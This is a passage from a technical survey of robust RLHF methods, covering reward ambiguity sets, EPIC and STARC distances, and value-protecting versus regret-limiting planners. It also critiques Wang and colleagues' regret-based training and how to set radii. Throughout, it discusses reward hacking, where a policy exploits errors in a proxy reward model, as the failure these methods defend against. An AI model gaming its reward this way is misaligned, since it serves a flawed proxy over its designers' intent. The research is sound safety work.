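Swapping the order of play is valid if the class of reward models is convex or behaves as if it were, which may not be true of neural networks. The last step also needs the KL penalty. An adversary that moves first tends to make several actions equally good, and without the penalty, a planner maximising the adversary's reward can pick any of them. For example, against the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5, always taking action 1 is optimal under the adversary's reward, but an even split between actions 1 and 2 has a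 better worst case. The penalty makes the planner's best reply unique, so that reply must also be the policy with the best worst case.

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any policy covered by the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their bound includes the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of rewards. At R = 5 this factor is over 22,000, so the bound is uninformative until the data include more than seven million comparisons.

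The experiments used two language models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, with η = 0.005. GPT-4 judged responses to 150 held-out prompts and preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. With so few prompts, a win rate below about 58% could plausibly be due to chance. RPO also scored slightly higher on the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, RPO's length-adjusted win rate was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for the beta model, and 15.5% against 15.4% for the gemma model. Liu and colleagues also report that RPO keeps the probability of annotators' preferred responses higher during training, but RPO trains the model to do this, so the result isn't independent evidence of less over-optimisation.

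In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty, arguing that combining it with an adversary makes the planner too cautious. They fine-tune the reward model to lower the scores of responses selected by best-of-n sampling, relative to those of baseline responses, while still fitting the preference comparisons. For any reward, no best-of-n policy scores higher than the one that selects responses using that reward, so the inner maximisation only requires drawing n responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

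On a standard task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the new reward model beat the human-written summary 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with an ordinary one. PPO without a KL penalty also did about as well as DPO, RPO and χPO, or better, even though it moved far from the reference policy. This is good evidence that distance from a reference policy is only a rough proxy for reward error. But a response that the base model gives once in a million times will hardly ever appear among n samples, so the fine-tuning can lower its score only by generalising from other responses, and PPO could still find it.

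*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives its training penalty from a worst case over an ellipsoidal confidence set, assuming a linear reward model. It uses the spread of the fine-tuned model's responses in place of the spread of the compared pairs, and justifies this by noting that annotators usually compare responses from that model.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

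Adding a constant to every reward value does not change the predicted preferences that define a preference ball, but rescaling the values does. The reward (10, 8, 2) predicts that annotators choose action 1 over action 2 about 88% of the time, which the data may strongly contradict. Scale is irrelevant if the designer wants to know only whether two rewards favour the same behaviour.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first distance designed to ignore it, called EPIC. They treat two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward R to

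R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, and the potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

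In a one-step problem, the conversion just subtracts the average reward. If all actions count equally, the correlation is then the cosine of the angle between the two centred reward vectors. This table shows the angle and the other distances, with the preference distance averaged over all three pairs.

| Reward | ℓ1 distance | Preference distance (nats) | Angle | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
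| (10, 8, 2) | 18 | 1.23 | 0° | 1 |
| (6, 5.8, 5.2) | 15 | 0 | 0° | 1 |
| (0.85, 0.95, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.005 | 21° | 2 |

Only the angle puts the reward with a different best action furthest away.

Gleave and colleagues wanted their distance, EPIC, to remain informative when the environment changes. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The planner goes to A, so a test of its behaviour reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the planner goes to C, the user's least preferred state. EPIC detects the difference in advance because it also compares rewards on transitions that the planner never makes.

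A small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward to

16K · ‖R‖₂ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions of the two optimal policies. This is a loose bound. In the running example, the nearest reward that makes actions 1 and 2 tie is at an EPIC distance of 0.12. The bound there is more than 4, although the largest possible loss under r̂ is 0.8.

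Skalse and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which is that the bound scales with the size of the reward function. That size can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to it can still be most of the gap between the best and worst policies. Their distances, called STARC metrics, use the environment's dynamics to remove one more harmless difference between reward functions. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. STARC metrics then scale each reward function to a standard size and measure the distance between the results.

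A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range of returns. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that some switch between policies would look acceptable under one reward and lose a lot under the other. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so a designer can choose whichever is more convenient. EPIC has no such lower bound because it is deliberately independent of the environment, and in an environment where actions have no effect on what happens, no reward error causes any loss.

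In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC's exact conversion needs every transition, which limits it to small environments, so researchers estimate it from samples. Skalse and colleagues did the same for a STARC distance in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimates put five rewards in the right order, but they placed two equivalent rewards 0.90 apart, when the true distance was 0, and opposite rewards 1.71 apart. Such estimates are good enough for ranking reward models but less suitable for setting a ball's radius, which is an absolute distance.

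A distance that doesn't depend on scale also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If every reward is really ten times larger than estimated, every loss is too, yet the distance between the true and estimated rewards is zero. A ball defined by this distance can represent uncertainty about which action is best, but not the possibility that one mistake would be catastrophic.

### The worst case within an angle

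EPIC and STARC are tools for evaluating rewards, and neither paper plans against the worst reward in a ball. The obstacle is the scaling step, which puts rewards of a standard size on a curved or faceted surface. This surface isn't convex, so the usual duality doesn't apply. However, Karwowski and colleagues found a simple formula for the angle.

They project each reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ, which removes shaping and constants, and consider all rewards of the estimate's size within an angle θ of it. In a one-step problem, let g be the centred estimate, here (0.33, 0.13, −0.47) with length 0.59. Draw a line from the uniform policy in the direction of g, and let h(π) be a policy's distance from that line. For θ up to 90° and any policy with at least the uniform policy's estimated return, the worst-case advantage over the uniform policy is

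cos θ · (π · g) − sin θ · ‖g‖ · h(π)

The adversary tilts the reward by θ away from the policy. This penalises a policy that deviates from the direction of the estimated reward, since the deviation might have zero or negative value. The expression is concave, so the planner can maximise it as easily as the worst case over an ℓ2 ball.

In the running example, the planner always takes action 1 when θ is below 13.9°, the smallest angle at which some reward makes actions 1 and 2 tie. For any larger θ below 90°, the best policy is (4/7, 3/7, 0), which lies on the line, so h is zero. Increasing θ doesn't push the planner towards choosing uniformly, as enlarging an ℓ2 ball would, because moving along the line is an improvement under every reward within 90° of the estimate.

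Karwowski and colleagues also turn the angle into a rule for stopping training early. They prove that some reward within θ of the estimate ranks policy A above policy B exactly when

(B's estimated return − A's) / ‖x_B − x_A‖ < sin θ · ‖g‖

The left-hand side is the gain in estimated return per unit of change in occupancy. Training should stop at the first step whose gain falls below the threshold. If the gains shrink steadily, as they do under steepest ascent, the policy at that point has the best worst-case return of any policy on the training path. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would stop immediately. In the running example, steepest ascent from the uniform policy moves along the line to (4/7, 3/7, 0) and then along the edge to (1, 0, 0). The gain on the second leg is 0.14 per unit, so the rule skips that leg if θ exceeds 13.9°.

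The rule prevented every drop in the intended reward in the small MDPs tested, but it often stopped training too early. The average loss from stopping early ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, even though unrestricted training had caused a drop in only 19.3% of experiments. Losses were smaller when the estimate was close to the intended reward. The rule also requires occupancy measures, and estimating these in large problems is resource-intensive and noisy. If the designer's θ is smaller than the true angle, training may continue past the peak, and the intended reward can then fall as far as it would have without the rule.

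## Protecting value or limiting regret

The same ball can lead to different policies, depending on the planner's objective. So far the planner has mostly protected value by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return. It can instead limit regret, the gap between its policy's return and the best return available under the same reward. In the running example, with an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5, protecting value means splitting the probability evenly between actions 1 and 2, while limiting regret means giving them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

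### What the regret adversary does

The worst-case regret of a policy π is

max over r in the ball of ( max over π′ of π′ · r − π · r )

The adversary picks the reward that maximizes the planner's regret, which is how much more the best rival policy π′ would earn than the planner's own. If the planner always takes action 1, the adversary can raise action 2's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, for a regret of 0.3. If the planner splits evenly between actions 1 and 2, the adversary raises action 1's reward from 1 to 1.5. The planner then gets 1.15, for a regret of 0.35.

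| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.59 | **0.21** |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | **0.65** | 0.35 |

By this measure, the even split is worse than not hedging. It protects the planner if action 1 is overrated, but it loses half of action 1's advantage if the estimate is right or too low.

Adding a constant to every reward changes the policy's return and the rival's by the same amount, so regret stays the same. A planner that limits regret therefore needs no baseline when the ball comes from comparison data. In the earlier example with 25 comparisons of actions 1 and 2, the planner's choice depended on the baseline. A planner that limits regret takes action 1 with probability 0.62 and action 2 with probability 0.38, whatever the baseline.

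Worst-case regret is also an upper bound on how much the planner could gain from better information. If it is 0.21, learning the intended reward exactly would improve the return by at most 0.21, provided that this reward is in the ball. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a method that queries the user about the reward until the worst-case regret is small enough. The paper attributes the regret criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

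### The closed form and the water-filling policy

Wang and colleagues found a simple formula for worst-case regret in a one-step problem. The adversary and the rival are both maximising, so we can fix the rival first and find the worst reward for that rival. The difference in return is (π′ − π) · r, and the largest value it can take in the ball is

(π′ − π) · r̂ + δ‖π′ − π‖\*

This is the dual-norm argument used for value, applied to the difference between two policies. The expression is convex in π′, so its maximum is at a corner of the set of policies, where the rival always takes a single action. Writing eᵢ for the policy that always takes action i, the worst-case regret is

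max over i of { r̂ᵢ − π · r̂ + δ‖eᵢ − π‖\* }

With n actions, the planner only has to check n rivals.

For an ℓ1 ball, ‖eᵢ − π‖\* is 1 − πᵢ, and the formula becomes

δ − π · r̂ + max over i of ( r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ )

Wang and colleagues call r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ the action's uncovered reward. It is high when an action has a high estimated reward but the planner rarely takes it. The planner's objective is to reduce the highest uncovered reward without losing too much estimated return.

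The planner finds the best policy by gradually lowering a ceiling t on uncovered reward. At each t, every action whose estimate is above t needs a probability of at least (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and any leftover probability goes to action 1. In the running example at δ = 0.5, only action 1 is above the ceiling until t falls to 0.8. Below that, action 2 also needs some probability. At t = 0.65 the two actions need 0.7 and 0.3, which uses up all the probability, so the planner stops there.

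The planner may also stop before the probability runs out. Lowering the ceiling slightly lowers the maximum by the same amount, but moving probability away from action 1 reduces the estimated return. The loss exceeds the benefit once the sum of the gaps r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ over the actions above the ceiling exceeds δ. Wang and colleagues call the result a water-filling policy.

For radii δ between 0.2 and 1.4, the policy takes action 2 with probability 0.5 − 0.1/δ. This probability starts at zero and grows smoothly, while the value-protecting policy jumps to an even split as soon as δ passes 0.2. Above 1.4, the planner also takes action 3, and as the radius grows its policy moves from (4/7, 3/7, 0) towards uniform, along the line favoured under Karwowski and colleagues' worst case within an angle.

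Under an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary raises the reward of one neglected action by δ and lowers all the others by δ. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect regret, so this is equivalent to raising that one action's reward by 2δ, and the ℓ∞ ball gives the same policy as an ℓ1 ball of twice the radius. An ℓ∞ ball can therefore change the policy of a planner that limits regret, though it never changes the policy of one that protects value.

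| Ground norm, δ = 0.5 | Policy that protects value | Policy that limits regret | Worst-case regret of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.35 and 0.21 |
| ℓ2 | (0.65, 0.35, 0) | (0.64, 0.36, 0) | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.80 and 0.48 |

The choice of norm changes the policy less when the planner limits regret than when it protects value. When only two actions are worth taking, the regret-limiting policy depends only on action 1's estimated lead over the other action and on how far the ball lets that lead shift. The shift is 0.5 under ℓ1, about 0.71 under ℓ2 and 1.0 under ℓ∞. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers action 1's probability only from 0.7 to 0.6, although the worst-case regret more than doubles. Under ℓ2, the policy is almost the same whether the planner protects value or limits regret.

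### Why regret is harder in many-step problems

In a multi-step problem, each competing alternative is a whole policy. With S states and A actions, there are A^S deterministic policies, so checking them one by one is infeasible except in small problems.

A Bellman recursion doesn't help either. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that a policy's regret in a known MDP follows a recursion, which adds up how much worse each chosen action is than the best one. But that gap depends on the best return available from later states, so the adversary can't choose the worst reward in one state without knowing the rewards in the others, even when each state has its own error budget.

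*Regret-based Reward Elicitation* finds the worst reward and rival policy with a mixed integer program. Protecting value was faster but gave more conservative policies. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier speed up the search by considering only rivals that are best under some reward in the set. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they report that there are usually too many of these rivals for this to help, so they use a smaller selection and adjust it as the user answers questions.

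Other forms of regret are hard to compute too. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that computing worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball is NP-hard for a broad class of piecewise linear losses. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain, even if the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair.

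Regret is easier to limit, however, when the ambiguity set is an ℓ1 ball with one budget for the whole reward function, a case that suits reward errors. A policy's regret is convex in the reward, so the worst reward is always at a corner of the set. This ball has only 2SA corners, each of which changes the reward of one state-action pair by δ. The planner can solve an ordinary MDP at each corner to find the best return there, then use one linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. With 10 states and 10 actions, there are 200 small MDPs to solve.

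Giving each state its own ℓ1 budget raises the number of corners to (2A)^S, which is about 10 trillion in the same problem. Separate budgets make it easier to protect value because they allow a recursion, but they make this method of limiting regret impractical.

This difficulty doesn't arise for language models if we treat each complete response as one action. The response to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the regret problem splits into a separate one-step problem for each prompt. Wang and colleagues prove this for a policy that can choose its response probabilities for each prompt independently. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can only approximate the solution.

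### From the formula to a training method

A language model can't list all its possible responses, so Wang and colleagues turn the ℓ1 formula into an adjustment to the reward used in training. Minimising the regret is the same as maximising

π · r̂ − max over i of ( r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ )

The gradient of this objective equals the ordinary training gradient with a bonus of δ added to the reward of the response with the highest uncovered reward. In the running example, if the model always takes action 1, action 2 gets the bonus. This raises action 2's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, so training shifts probability towards it. Once action 2's probability passes 0.3, action 1 has the higher uncovered reward and gets the bonus instead.

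The response that should get the bonus will usually be missing from a small sample. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version:

τ log Σ exp( (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ )

This shares the bonus among responses in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ). Lowering the temperature τ brings the objective closer to the exact one but makes the objective harder to estimate from samples. The approximation error is at most τ log n, where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 2, responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, that bound is over 3,000, which is too loose to be useful for a model whose reward improves by one or two.

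For each prompt, the method draws G responses from the current model and estimates each one's share of the bonus by importance sampling, which gives more weight to responses that the model rarely produces. It then adds the bonuses to the estimated rewards and continues with ordinary GRPO. This adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities.

The probability of a complete response is too small to use directly, so Wang and colleagues divide it by the total for the group. They also scale the radius down from n possible responses to G sampled ones. They describe this as a numerical change that doesn't alter the objective, but the exact solution at their radius would be useless. Their default budget is 40 for a group of 16, which corresponds to a radius of 2.5n. At that radius, only the highest-scoring response could get a probability of more than a few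 multiples of 1/n. The other sensible responses would together get almost no probability, because they are such a tiny fraction of all strings. The rest would go to the string with the highest estimated reward, which may well be an exploit, or to gibberish.

The rescaled bonus has another problem. Let pₖ be response k's share of the group's total probability and δ̃ the scaled budget. The bonus is

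δ̃ · G · wₖ · pₖ, with wₖ proportional to exp( (r̂ₖ − δ̃pₖ)/τ ) / pₖ

and the weights wₖ add up to 1. A very improbable response takes nearly all the weight, but its bonus is then multiplied by its tiny pₖ. Suppose all 16 responses have the same estimated reward and one is a million times less probable than the most probable one. At a budget of 40, no bonus in the group is then larger than 0.001. Such differences should be common, since a 128-token response becomes a million times less probable if its tokens are on average about 10% less probable. If the code follows the published formula, the smooth method should therefore behave almost exactly like GRPO, and some other difference must explain its better results.

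### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 300 updates with five random seeds. The proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters. A separate, larger reward model scored responses to 512 held-out prompts. The comparison included PPO, GRPO, ensembles, BSPO (which discourages responses unlike those in the training data) and InfoRM (which penalises responses that look unusual in a compressed representation).

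| Method | Peak held-out improvement | Proxy improvement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting regret, smooth bonus | **1.43** | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Limiting regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Protecting value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

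The smooth version also used a budget that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The version that gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, which translates the exact formula most directly, did slightly worse than plain PPO and GRPO. The results therefore support the full method better than the theory behind it.

The comparison also favoured the winning method. Wang and colleagues chose its temperature and budget growth from a grid of 20 combinations, using the held-out reward model to judge them. They gave the value-protecting method the same budget information, but a radius that suits limiting regret may be far too large for protecting value. They also switched off the KL penalty for every method, so the PPO and GRPO results don't show how standard RLHF would have performed.

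The held-out reward model isn't a human judge. It labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the proxy, and any flaw it shares with the proxy wouldn't show up as over-optimisation. The policy was very small by current standards and its responses were short, so the ranking of methods might not carry over to larger systems.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two other proxies. When the proxy agreed with the held-out model on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly. At 73.6% agreement, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. One would expect this pattern if the methods differ mainly in how they handle errors in the proxy.

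### When the estimate ranks responses wrongly

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that supports their criticism of protecting value. If the estimate ranks every response correctly, the policy that limits regret earns at least as much intended reward as the one that protects value over the same ℓ1 ball. The regret-limiting policy also gives at least as much probability to the top j responses, for any number j.

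But if the ranking is correct, the best policy is to give the top response every time. With a correct estimate in the running example, that policy earns 1.0, limiting regret earns 0.94 and protecting value earns 0.9. The theorem shows that limiting regret, which gives less protection than protecting value, does better in a case where the planner needs no protection.

The order reverses when action 1 is overrated. If its intended reward is 0.5, protecting value earns 0.65, limiting regret earns 0.59 and always taking action 1 earns 0.5. If action 1 is the lava, the three policies earn −4.6, −6.8 and −10. A policy that hacks the reward exploits this kind of error, which can occur even when the reward model ranks most pairs correctly.

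A planner that limits regret can also stop hedging when there are more good alternatives. Suppose action 1 has an estimated reward of 1.0, several other actions have 0.8, and δ is 0.5. With two alternatives, the planner takes each with probability 0.2. With three or more, it always takes action 1. The adversary could raise the reward of any alternative, so the planner would have to put probability on all of them, which would lower its estimated return by more than it would reduce the regret the adversary could add.

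The earlier example with 1,000 responses has the same pattern of estimates. Protecting value guaranteed 0.7997 there, but a planner that limits regret always gives the top response, which guarantees only 0.5. (According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the large-radius case, this planner would hedge here, but under their theorem it would not.) At this radius, the ℓ1 ball doesn't protect a planner that limits regret against one badly overrated response. A larger radius restores some hedging, and Wang and colleagues scale theirs with the number of responses, but a larger radius also lets the adversary make much larger errors on a single response.

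They also argue from how well the data cover different policies. Their regret bound for the planner that protects value depends on how often the best policy's responses appear in the data. The bound for the planner that limits regret depends on the difference between the best policy and its plausible rivals, so behaviour that the policies share cancels out. This gives a tighter bound if every policy stays close to a reference policy, but can give a looser one otherwise. Suppose the best response makes up 10% of the data and a plausible rival makes up 0.1%. If the average reward error over the data is at most ε, the bounds are 20ε for protecting value and at least 2,000ε for limiting regret. The second bound is larger because limiting regret requires allowing for the possibility that the rival is excellent, while a planner that protects value can ignore a rival with so little data.

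Limiting regret has worked well where the training process can use the true reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal because it matches the true goal in almost all training levels. In one game, only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, and agents trained on randomly selected levels learned the proxy. An adversary that selected levels by regret usually chose the distinguishing levels more often, because an agent pursuing the proxy does badly on them. Agents trained this way learned the true goal. The adversary could find these levels because it measured regret by the true reward. A planner with only an estimated reward has to rely on the ball to include rewards that differ from the estimate in the ways the true reward does.

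### When a loss is worse than a missed gain

Regret counts losing 10 and missing a gain of 10 as equally bad. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one is worth either 12 or −10. A planner that limits regret takes the risky action 55% of the time, because always playing safe could miss a gain of 12, while a planner that protects value never takes it. If −10 stands for a fatal drug interaction or a deleted database, most designers would want the planner that protects value.

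Low regret doesn't guarantee an acceptable result, since under some reward every available policy may do badly. A designer who needs a system to stay above a minimum standard has to check its worst-case return directly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes a similarly cautious approach for language models, proposing a training objective that provably reduces risk by accounting for the variance of the reward estimates.

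Protecting value can be just as unreasonable when there is little to lose. If the risky action is worth either 1,000 or −0.01, the planner still rejects it. Limiting regret suits tasks like editing or summarising, where a poor response does little harm and excessive caution makes the system less useful.

The designer can also combine the two criteria by setting a minimum worst-case return and choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case regret among those that meet it. In a one-step problem with an ℓ1 ball, this is still a linear program. With a minimum of 0.62 in the running example, the planner chooses (0.6, 0.4, 0), which has a worst-case regret of 0.28. The minimum should be below 0.65, the highest return that any policy can guarantee at this radius.

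## Setting the radius and checking the result

The same radius can give a tiny ball under one distance and a huge one under another, so a designer has to know what the radius measures before choosing it. The choice is also difficult because the most damaging reward errors tend to be ones nobody has observed.

### What a radius measures

Under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, δ is in the same units as the reward. A Mahalanobis radius counts standard deviations.

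For a KL ball around an ensemble of equally weighted models, a radius of log 2 (0.69 nats) is enough to discard half of them. The radius of a preference ball is measured in nats per comparison, and the radius of a ball defined by an angle is a loss of correlation with the estimate.

A designer can compare distances by choosing one policy and finding, for each distance, the radius that lowers the policy's worst-case value by the same amount. Preference balls and angles leave an additive constant undetermined, so the value should be an advantage over some baseline. The table compares radii for the policy that always takes action 1, with action 2 as the baseline. Each radius is just large enough to turn action 1's estimated lead of 0.2 into a worst-case deficit of 0.2. The table uses the earlier ensemble, in which three models score action 1 at 1.4 and a fourth scores it at −0.2.

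| Distance | What the radius limits | Matched radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Total reward error | 0.40 |
| ℓ2 | Root of the summed squared errors | 0.28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest reward error | 0.20 |
| KL, four-model ensemble | Nats of reweighting | 0.14 |
| Total variation, same ensemble | Probability moved between models | 0.25 |
| Predicted preferences, all pairs equally | Nats per comparison | 0.01 |
| Angle | Loss of correlation | 28°, a correlation of 0.88 |

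Using a radius of 0.2 for every distance would give very different amounts of caution. An ℓ1 ball of that radius can shift action 1's lead by 0.2, but a preference ball of 0.2 nats can shift it by about 1.9.

Radii that match for one policy may not match for another. With the radii in the table, each of the three norm balls can also lower action 2's lead over action 3 by 0.4, but the two ensemble balls can't lower it at all, because the four models agree about those actions. The designer should therefore match the radii on the policies the planner is choosing between, then check a second pair.

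### What the guarantee covers

If the intended reward r\* is in the ball, every policy x satisfies

x · r\* ≥ min over r in the ball of x · r

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. The inequality holds for all policies at once, so the planner can search for the policy with the highest guarantee without making that guarantee less reliable. Estimated returns don't have this property, because of the optimizer's curse.

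The bound can hold even when r\* is outside the ball. If action 3 is really worth 5.0, then r\* is an ℓ1 distance of 4.8 from the estimate, but an even split between actions 1 and 2 still earns 0.9. The bound fails only if the unexpected errors lower the chosen policy's return below it.

For a norm ball, there is a limit to how badly it can fail. If r\* is at a distance D greater than δ, the true return is at least

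guaranteed return − (D − δ) · ‖x‖\*

At δ = 0.5, the even split has a guaranteed return of 0.65. If action 1 is the lava, D is 11, and the limit allows the return to fall a further 10.5 × 0.5 = 5.25. The policy then earns −4.6, which is exactly at the limit. The planner calculates 0.65 whether or not action 1 is the lava, so the designer gets no warning. A KL ball around an ensemble has no such limit, because a reward that no mixture of the models can produce is infinitely far away.

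### Why sampling error gives too small a radius

Statistical theory can supply a radius that covers r\* with a chosen probability. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for uncertain transitions. They estimate a transition model from each episode and centre a Wasserstein ball on the resulting set of models. With enough data, their radius in each state is proportional to

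( log(c/ε) / n )^(1/m)

where n is the number of observed transitions from that state, m is the number of state-action pairs (if more than two) and c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − ε, the policy's average return on newly drawn transition models is then at least its worst-case value.

This radius shrinks extremely slowly because the ball has to contain the whole distribution of transition models. With 10 states and 10 actions, m is 100, so halving the radius takes 2^100 times as much data. A planner that maximises expected return under uncertain rewards needs to cover only the mean reward, whose sampling error halves with four times as much data.

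The same distinction helps explain why the robust MDP in Ruan and colleagues' experiments was so conservative. Its 99% ellipsoid covered a single random draw of the reward vector, which required a radius of 11.7 standard deviations. An ellipsoid that covers the mean reward is enough for expected return. If the covariance is known, its 99% radius is only 1.17 standard deviations with 100 samples and 0.52 with 500.

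These calculations cover only sampling error. Derman and Mannor treat the model estimated from each episode as an exact draw from the true distribution, although a short episode gives a noisy estimate. For RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe how standard theory produces confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores, whose precision depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. They consider valid intervals for RLHF largely an open problem. The theory assumes a fixed list of items, but a language model keeps producing new responses. Annotators also differ, and developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones.

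Even a valid interval can be far too narrow if the reward model has the wrong form. Suppose quality rises by 0.5 for each unit of length up to a length of 1, then falls by 0.5 per unit. Annotators compare only responses shorter than 1, and the designer fits a straight line. The fitted slope is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02. For a response of length 4, the line predicts a reward of 2.0, with a 95% interval of about ±0.16, but the true reward is −1.0. More comparisons of short responses would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 2.0.

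Optimisation makes this failure likely by moving the policy towards responses unlike those in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise. The held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the reward model scores the optimised policy's responses.

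### Cross-validation and pilot comparisons

Ruan and colleagues chose their parameters by cross-validation, computing a policy from part of the data for each candidate setting and scoring it on the rest. This suited their tests, where the training samples and the final test rewards came from the same source. When the reward model is biased, the held-out data share the bias. The estimate then looks accurate and larger radii seem needlessly cautious, so cross-validation tends to select too small a radius.

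Comparing the proxy with a better evaluator on a pilot sample can reveal some of that bias. Wang and colleagues describe scoring the initial policy's responses to a small set of prompts with both the proxy and a stronger reward model. For each prompt, the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' scores gives a first guess at the ℓ1 radius. They then tune the remaining settings on separate prompts, using the stronger model's scores.

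The two sets of scores must be on the same scale. If the stronger model scores the actions in the running example 5.6, 5.8 and 5.2, the raw ℓ1 difference from r̂ is 14.6, but most of that comes from a harmless constant offset. Subtracting the median difference, 5.0, from each action's difference leaves a total of 0.4, all of it on action 1.

A more serious weakness is that a pilot on the initial policy's responses measures the proxy where it is likely to be most accurate. An exploit that the initial policy produces once in a million responses will almost certainly be missing from the pilot, but training may make it common.

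### A budget that grows with drift

Wang and colleagues respond to this problem by enlarging the radius as the policy moves away from its starting point. They justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which follows from the penalised KL formula for ensembles. That formula showed that, for any distribution Q,

E_Q[R] + λ · KL(Q‖P₀) ≥ −λ log E[exp(−R/λ)]

with the last average taken under P₀. Let h(a) be the absolute error in the estimated reward of response a. Now replace Q with the current policy π, P₀ with the initial policy π₀, R with −h, and λ with 1/λ. Rearranging gives

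E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) · KL(π‖π₀) + (1/λ) · log E_π₀[exp(λh)]

The left-hand side is the average error on the responses that the policy now gives. Training software can estimate the KL divergence from samples. The last term is unknown, because it depends on the true errors, but it involves only the initial policy and so doesn't change during training. Wang and colleagues therefore treat it as a constant and set

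budget = base budget + α · KL(π‖π₀)

with the coefficient α in the role of 1/λ. The KL divergence affects only the size of the ball here.

The unknown constant can be large even when a pilot finds no errors. Suppose the estimate is exact except that it overrates one exploit by 20, and the initial policy produces that exploit once in a million times. At λ = 1, the last term is 6.2. A policy that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the initial policy, so a rule with α = 1 and no base budget allows for an average error of 13.8. The actual error is 20, and the difference is the 6.2 term that the rule omits. With α = 2, the rule allows for 27.6, which is enough. But choosing between the two coefficients requires knowing how large the rare errors are.

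In the experiments, Wang and colleagues define the growing budget as α times the KL divergence, without the base term. The planner therefore starts with no protection, which would be right only if the proxy were exact on the initial policy's responses. The inequality also bounds an average error, whereas an ℓ1 budget limits the total error over responses, so α can't be read directly as 1/λ.

The budget seems to have worked as a tuning parameter rather than an estimate of error. With α = 10 and a KL divergence of about 32 at the best point in training, the budget was roughly 300 for a group of 16 responses, or about 19 per response. At that point, the improvement measured by the proxy was only 1.10 higher than that measured by the held-out model, although the two models' scales may differ. The selected α was the largest of the five values tried, so a larger one might have scored better.

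A linear rule is also a crude fit to how errors grow. As the section on reference policies showed, the possible overestimate for normally distributed errors grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so a linear budget that is right early in training will be too large later. KL divergence can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a change in formatting that the reward model scores correctly.

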